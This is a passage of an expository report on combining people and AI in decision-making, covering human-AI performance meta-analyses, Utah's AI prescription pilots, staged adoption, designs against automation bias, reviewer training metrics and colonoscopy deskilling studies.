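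The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly in 81% of photographs without the AI and 90% with it. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time without the AI and 69% with it, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

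Most of those systems predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the data, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison, the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each step, and results varied widely between studies. Still, both analyses found the same pattern, in almost entirely separate sets of studies.

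The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a job. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show an effect. The newer finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from others in other ways. Still, it suggests asking the four questions about each part of a job rather than the whole. For instance, writing a doctor's letter involves retrieving test results, deciding what they mean and explaining this to a worried patient, and the answers may differ for each part.

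Medical studies from 2026 mostly fit the same pattern. In *RareLens* (2026), a specialised model made physicians substantially better at handling rare diseases, but even with its help they did not match the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

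Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found an exception in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, which analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. When people could discuss the questions with a model, their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

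Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice but could not discuss it. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that talking with an AI may help people notice errors they would miss if they saw only its recommendation. But the two experiments used different tasks, people and AI systems, so the conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. Both language models also date from 2024, and a current model would solve more of the questions unaided, leaving less for a partner to add.

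### Whether a person should still decide

If AI alone does better than a person with AI, requiring a person to decide makes the average result worse. In the hotel-review experiment, human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. It also takes time that some people may not have. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices were reasons to find out whether AI could help. A patient who waits two months for a human decision may be worse off than one who gets a slightly less reliable answer from AI today, and considerably worse off if the AI's answer is more reliable.

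People who favour keeping a person in charge can reply that experiments test only part of the job. The experiments usually supply all the relevant information and score the answer against a key. A doctor in a clinic may learn something during the conversation that is not in the record, or notice that the record belongs to someone else. Some decisions have no answer key because they depend on what the patient values. NSW Health reports that experts and professional bodies consider AI better suited to supporting clinicians than to replacing them, since many medical decisions require ethical judgement and rapport. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there may also be legal or safety reasons against full automation. Bainbridge's warning that unused skills decay also applies to making decisions.

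*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person decides if they disagree. Across more than 50,000 human choices, this arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except where people did no better than chance. People given advice could not distinguish right from wrong advice well enough, and they also used it too little. The comparison does not establish that involving people is better than leaving the decision to a stronger AI.

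The evidence seems to favour deciding by type of case whether the AI can act without a person's approval. If local tests show that the AI does better alone, errors are easy to correct and the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't, routine approval probably takes more time than the added safety justifies. People could spend that time on audits instead. Where a person has information the AI lacks, or the choice depends on someone's wishes, the experiments give little reason to take the decision away from people.

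### Tools that drift onto unsuitable tasks

Even with a list of suitable tasks, people still try a general-purpose tool on other work. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) draws on UK Government Communications' experience of introducing Assist, a generative AI tool that communications staff now use in more than 200 government organisations. The toolkit is for teams introducing AI and focuses on the ordinary decisions through which well-meaning people cause harm.

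The toolkit sorts these risks into six categories: poor output that nobody catches, "task-tool mismatch", emotional reactions to AI, disruption to the way people work, ethical breaches, and the loss of human contact or too much faith in technical solutions. Task-tool mismatch means using a tool for something it was not designed for or does badly. To find such uses, the Assist team surveyed and interviewed users and read random samples of anonymised prompts. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team asked whether Assist did these tasks well and, if not, whether they could improve it. Where a team cannot improve the tool, the toolkit recommends directing users to one that suits the task. It also warns that people who get poor results from an unsuitable use may give up on the tool altogether, so a mismatch can lead to under-reliance.

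Managers can cause mismatches too. In one of the toolkit's invented examples, a manager cuts staff, assuming that an AI assistant will take over their work, including parts that depend on relationships and knowledge of the institution. In another, an organisation automates every easy task so that its employees can concentrate on difficult ones. The employees lose the rest that the easy tasks gave them and become exhausted and less productive, a problem that a team looking only at error rates would have missed.

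The Assist team listed more than 100 possible risks, ranked them by likelihood and severity, and kept 33 to monitor. It gave each member one category of risk to watch and set aside 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss what they had noticed. The toolkit also cautions against relying on human oversight alone. It recommends that reviewers have the expertise to judge an output, enough time to do so and the authority to challenge it. In the checking rule, all three raise *d*, and the time also raises *c*. The toolkit describes what the team did but does not report how far errors fell, so it is useful mainly for its questions.

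### From local tests to wider use

A task may look suitable on all four questions and still go badly with a particular hospital's patients or a particular school's pupils. Staged adoption therefore gives the tool more autonomy only as evidence builds up that it works in that setting.

The organisation should first validate the tool locally, using past cases that include difficult and unusual ones, and compare the tool's results with current practice as well as with the correct answers. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also advises local validation. NSW Health explains that developers have built most medical AI models on small or unrepresentative sets of data, often from one institution, and that such models may not work elsewhere. Its summary includes a proposal that hospitals keep a register of their AI tools, with the version of each, the results of local validation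 and a comparison with current care. The version should be recorded because a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves, and the organisation should then repeat at least some of its tests.

Next, the tool can run on live cases without anyone acting on its output. This exposes problems that tests on past cases may miss, such as missing data or results that arrive too late to be useful. Because staff do not see the output, their decisions provide a fair baseline, but this stage cannot show how they will respond to the AI's advice. A supervised pilot can test that, with a small group using the tool and a person approving each output before it takes effect. If the pilot goes well, the organisation can extend the tool to more people and move from checking every output in advance to checking a sample afterwards.

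The organisation should decide before the pilot what results would justify the next stage and what would make it pause or stop. Stopping becomes harder once it has paid for a tool and reorganised work around it, and people may explain away a bad result. All of this advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. NSW Health cautions that many of the measures in its summary come from theory, expert opinion or policy and that nobody has tested them in a working health system.

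### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is now trying a staged approach with real patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of approved skin treatments. It cannot prescribe oral drugs, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The task does well on the four questions because mild acne is rarely dangerous, a physician can check most of the decision from photographs, and nobody is meant to learn by doing the task.

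Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions retrospectively up to the 500th patient, and then check weekly samples. ABC News, in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead describe the last stage as a monthly sample of 10% of prescriptions, which the state treats as a minimum. Both also say that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

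To move to the next stage, Nolla Health needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also show that the system has never missed a "hard stop", a condition that should have made it refuse the case. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. Nolla Health says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. It also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

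Agreement with physicians is a convenient but imperfect target. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before forming a view may agree with it because of automation bias, and physicians also disagree among themselves. The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is counted, as Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals in the first five months. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Counting agreement from either reviewer can only raise the figure. A State of Utah presentation made a more useful comparison and found that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each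 other.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state's AI office to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article from the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state pointed out in its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The AI office has since tightened the pilot's criteria. Doctronic could originally leave the fully supervised phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, the AI could have qualified mainly on routine blood-pressure renewals and then, without full supervision, renewed drugs it had hardly handled.

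About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update. It also reported no robust evidence that patients benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Starting with safety is understandable, but a state must eventually measure the benefit to know whether ending a pilot would protect patients or deprive them of something useful.

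### What a clean record can show

If there are no serious errors in the first 100 acne cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the rate is *r* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The actual rate may be much lower, but it would take more error-free cases to show that with 95% confidence.

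The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*). The last column of the table uses the 70% detection rate from the earlier example.

| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers catch all errors | Highest plausible rate if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.86% |
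| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.014% |

A serious error rate of 0.6% would affect six in every 1,000 patients. That may be tolerable for a skin cream, where "serious" might mean a bad reaction, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner. A hospital that wants to use AI for riskier treatments than those for acne therefore needs a much longer trial, or safeguards that do not depend on the AI being right. Checking only a sample of prescriptions makes it take even longer to gather enough evidence. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them, a month with no serious errors found again shows only that the rate is probably below 3%, though evidence accumulates over several months and patients may report side effects themselves.

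The agreement target has the same uncertainty. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events proves even less while physicians approve every prescription, because they should stop the dangerous ones before they harm a patient. During that stage, the state would learn more by counting the serious errors that physicians caught.

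Strict stopping rules can also remove a good tool. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, while the physicians it would replace make one in 200, the system still has a 39% chance of making at least one over 500 cases. A rule that permanently ended the pilot after one such error would often discard the safer option. Utah's rule instead returns the system to full review, which gives the state time to find out whether the error was bad luck or a fault that will recur.

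## Designing work so that people check AI output

Supervised pilots such as Utah's depend on reviewers noticing errors, and how many they notice depends partly on what the tool shows them and when. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues published in 2025, gives product teams three aims. Users should have accurate expectations of the tool, including what mistakes it makes and how often. The product should signal when to verify an output, for instance by highlighting words the model generated with low confidence. Verification should be easy, which may require sources or explanations. Microsoft warns that many of these designs can backfire, so teams should test them with users.

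### Judging first and waiting

The most direct design is cognitive forcing, which usually means having users record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Any disagreement is then hard to miss. Some tutoring systems go further and withhold the answer altogether.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the design, people answered before seeing its suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. In the comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

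When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases with forcing and 8% without, but people who had no AI found it in 49%. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not clearly differ.

Across all cases, people's accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so these averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the cases the AI got right. Forcing probably made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

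A delay works only if people use the time to think about the case. Someone who handles 100 outputs a day, with a 30-second delay on each, would wait 50 minutes in total and might well read email instead. A delay may also make advice arrive too late to be useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic software helped physicians who saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis but barely helped those who saw them afterwards.

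Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. For long documents, asking users to write their own version first would also defeat the purpose of using AI. A short question may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people were given writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, participants had to identify what the plan assumed, consider how changing a key step would affect the result, or do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, and combining the two brought no further benefit. Participants nevertheless found the question about changing a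 step more helpful, so a team choosing between the two by user survey would have picked the less effective one.

### AI as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two workflows among 70 American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In one group, 27 physicians could see its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and revised or kept their answers. Both groups could also see a table of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

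| Workflow | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reference sources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The scores come from a 19-point marking scheme that covers reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The first row shows the second-opinion group's answers before they consulted the AI. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be a rounded median. Neither group of physicians differed significantly from the AI alone, whose score is based on only 30 answers.

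The trial had enough participants to detect a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two workflows, so the 3-point gap it found does not show which is better overall. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

That result may not count against judging first, because the AI's second opinion was not independent. The AI had received the physicians' answers, and its own answers moved towards them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Physicians could avoid this by keeping their own answer out of the chat until the AI has responded.

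Everett and colleagues also recorded what each physician in the second-opinion arm changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial shows the net benefit of that advice better than it shows how well physicians resist wrong advice.

In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, access to an ordinary version of GPT-4 hardly helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the improvement. One likely reason is that every physician had to obtain a full AI analysis, which leaves less room for under-reliance. Their participants were also more used to generative AI, as 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

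### Confidence scores and explanations

An uncertainty display puts a percentage, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure" beside the AI's answer, to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an AI judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative and got eight wrong. Seven of the eight were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so a person who checked only those 25 could have caught nearly all the errors. The AI had high confidence in the other wrong answer, and an uncertainty display steers people away from checking such answers. The researchers had to correct the model's confidence scores before using them, because the raw scores did not match how often it was right.

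People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When the AI also explained its answer by highlighting the phrases that supported it, people judged 88% correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores for book reviews or law-school admission questions either. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong.

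Readers may take an AI's explanation as a sign of competence, even when designers included it to expose faulty reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations raised agreement with an LLM's right answers from 67% to 78% and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed with wrong answers so often because the questions were deliberately difficult.

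Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI's answer was wrong, people still reached the right one 30% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself, and 17% of the time if it was consistent. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove this clue. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

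The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that the format of AI output matters too. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications made a clear difference. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, but 63% to 80% of the time with the list. A list of five may look complete enough that people stop considering other possibilities.

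Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, while the first diagnosis on its list was right in 65%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared when they kept only cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. However, this restriction also removed cases where the format could have mattered most.

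### Links to evidence

A link to a source lets the reader check the AI's claim against something other than more AI text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding three links to an answer without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73%. Few designs improve both. But when the answer had both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, almost as high as when it had neither.

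Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link to a source. Some said that having links made an answer more credible, which is a problem if the links do not support it. People took about twice as long on tasks where they clicked (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). When the AI was wrong, they were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not, though people who choose to click may also be more careful in other ways.

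In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window as the AI's verdicts. They asked 208 people to review verdicts on eight factual claims, four of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim, then use the verdict or ask for more research. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

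Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty about it, did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but they made participants less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations do less harm when readers can compare them with the evidence. Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped.

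### A second model as a check

Another approach is to have other models rate the AI's answer and show the user the result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026 by the team behind the Qazi trial, tested this. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. These cues raised scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial could not separate their effects.

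The case-specific rating averaged ratings from three LLMs of different families. According to the trial's registration, the planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 would be rating advice from the same model. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

Averaging the models' confidence can hide one model's doubt. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models are completely confident in a wrong diagnosis and the third gives it 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. If all three share the error and are completely confident, the light is green, and a physician who had doubts now has a reason to drop them. Tests with planted errors may understate this danger, because the raters would not necessarily make those mistakes themselves, whereas they often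 would make the same mistakes as a real LLM. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the resulting blind spot. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

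*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies this to a model that accepts 10% of false claims. The error rates are illustrative. The correlations are averages from one of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family.

| Checking model | Correlation | False claims both accept | First model's errors caught |
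|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 5%, independent errors | 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Accepts 5%, different family | 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
| Accepts 5%, same family | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| Accepts 2%, same family | 0.36 | 1.7% | 83% |

When two models' errors are even modestly correlated, several times as many errors get past both as when their errors are independent. A more accurate checker from the same model family also lets fewer errors through than a less accurate one from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to the share of false claims that both accepted. The models judged fixed statements, and errors may be more correlated when one model reviews text that another has written.

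Using several models does not solve the problem if the user sees only their combined answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Showing reviewers the dissenting answers would let them see correct answers that the vote discards, but would also give them many false alarms.

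### Time, annoyance and rejected good advice

The meal experiment allows a rough estimate of when forcing pays. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and, by the calculation above, lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If both effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when

19*p* > 5(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the AI's error rate. The break-even point is about 21%. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is uncertain and could be zero, and the calculation, like overall accuracy, treats all errors as equally serious.

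Like the alarms described earlier, most warning lights are false when errors are rare. If a red light appears on 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, 89% of red lights correctly mark wrong advice when half the advice is wrong, as in the accuracy-cue trial. That share falls to 14% when only 2% of the advice is wrong.

People also tend to dislike the designs that reduce over-reliance. In the meal experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs they trusted and liked less tended to produce better answers when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing. In a busy clinic, people who don't enjoy it might click through the extra step without thinking, or they might stop using the tool and so rely on it too little.

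It therefore seems sensible to show evidence beside every output, where checking it takes users little effort, and to reserve forced checks for decisions with serious consequences or outputs flagged by a warning. Microsoft recommends measuring accuracy, time and satisfaction when testing aids to verification. Teams should measure users' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI output.

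## Training users and keeping their own skills

A warning or a link to a source helps reviewers only if they can tell whether the marked passage is wrong. Training has to develop that ability, teach people to operate the tool, and maintain the skills they would need without it. Success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at the others. A doctor may write excellent prompts and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Another may catch every error today because of 20 years of unaided practice, but may lose that skill now that the tool has ended that practice.

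Operating a tool is probably the easiest of the three to teach. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) set out the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position that transplant staff should understand what a system is for, which patients its data came from, and its strengths and limits, but need not become technical experts. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) recommend also teaching physicians when to use a tool and whether to use it at all. Such knowledge does not make people good at catching errors. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had 20 hours of AI training.

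### Scoring caught errors and false alarms

Most tests of AI literacy do not measure whether people catch errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 16 AI-literacy scales, only three of which tested performance. A trainer can do better by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the trainees correct, although someone who distrusts everything would get the top mark if that count were the only measure.

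Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, propose counting false alarms too. They use signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong from their general readiness to object. Let *H* be the share of errors a person corrects and *F* the share of correct statements they needlessly change. The person's sensitivity is

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

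where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table compares two invented courses.

| | Errors caught | Correct statements changed | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| After course A | 80% | 33% | 1.28 |
| After course B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |

A trainer who counted only the errors people caught would rate the courses equally, although Course A merely made people more suspicious. In a document with 95 correct statements and five wrong ones, people who took Course A would catch four errors instead of two or three, but they would also change 31 correct statements instead of nine or ten.

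How suspicious a reviewer ought to be depends on how common errors are and what they cost. In the theory's terms, a reviewer should change a statement only if its suspicious features are at least β times as common in wrong statements as in correct ones, where

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless change ÷ cost of a missed error)

If 5% of statements are wrong and missing an error is 19 times as harmful as making a needless change, β is 1. If the tool improves and only 1% are wrong, β rises to about 5, so the reviewer should want much stronger evidence before changing anything. Training exercises usually contain many errors, and people who are just as suspicious at work may reject too much good output.

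Peh and colleagues suggest placing true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, to identify people who object to anything unfamiliar. Short tests need a correction, because the formula gives an infinite score to anyone who catches every error. The usual correction adds half a case to both the number of errors caught and the number missed, so three caught out of three become 3.5 out of 4, or 88%. Trainers must also decide whether trainees may use AI during the test. When the researchers gave a current model the source and a draft containing errors, it corrected all of them in all 15 attempts. A test that allowed this would measure the model's skill instead of the trainee's. The result also suggests that an organisation could leave some of this checking to AI.

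In the proposed test, people also lose access to the AI after submitting their work and then answer questions about what it says or does. This can identify people who submit good work they do not understand. In an earlier study that Peh and colleagues cite, about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. The proposed test has been tried only on simulated candidates, so nobody yet knows whether people who do well on it catch more errors at work.

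### Detection without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

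Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, so the same 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, continued to do some procedures without it. In those procedures, their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

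The centres' workload also rose at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

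Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, which is also below the 28.4% before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. If the AI helps detection, as most trials suggest, something was lowering detection on AI days as well. The cause could have been fading skill, but equally the schedule or a group of patients with fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

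### Detection before, during and after AI in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (an adenoma or other growth) measuring 5 mm or more.

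| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their unadjusted detection rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but the patients had also changed, and the difference almost disappeared after adjustment (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that using AI had neither improved nor eroded the doctors' unassisted detection.

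### Why the two studies do not settle the matter

The Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is removed. If so, both results could be right. A dip in the first few weeks would also be hard to see in an average over the whole final phase, in which most of the doctors did 80 or more procedures. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose AI fails now and then, and the Norwegian result to one that plans to give up its AI.

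The studies also differed in what they counted. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study left out smaller polyps, based on the doctor's estimate of their size by eye. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure stayed the same in Poland, so the doctors there may have missed mainly small growths, many of which the Norwegian measure would have left out.

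Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. This matters especially for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, whose first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Doctors at that stage normally improve, so an unchanged rate might mean that a loss of skill cancelled out the improvement.

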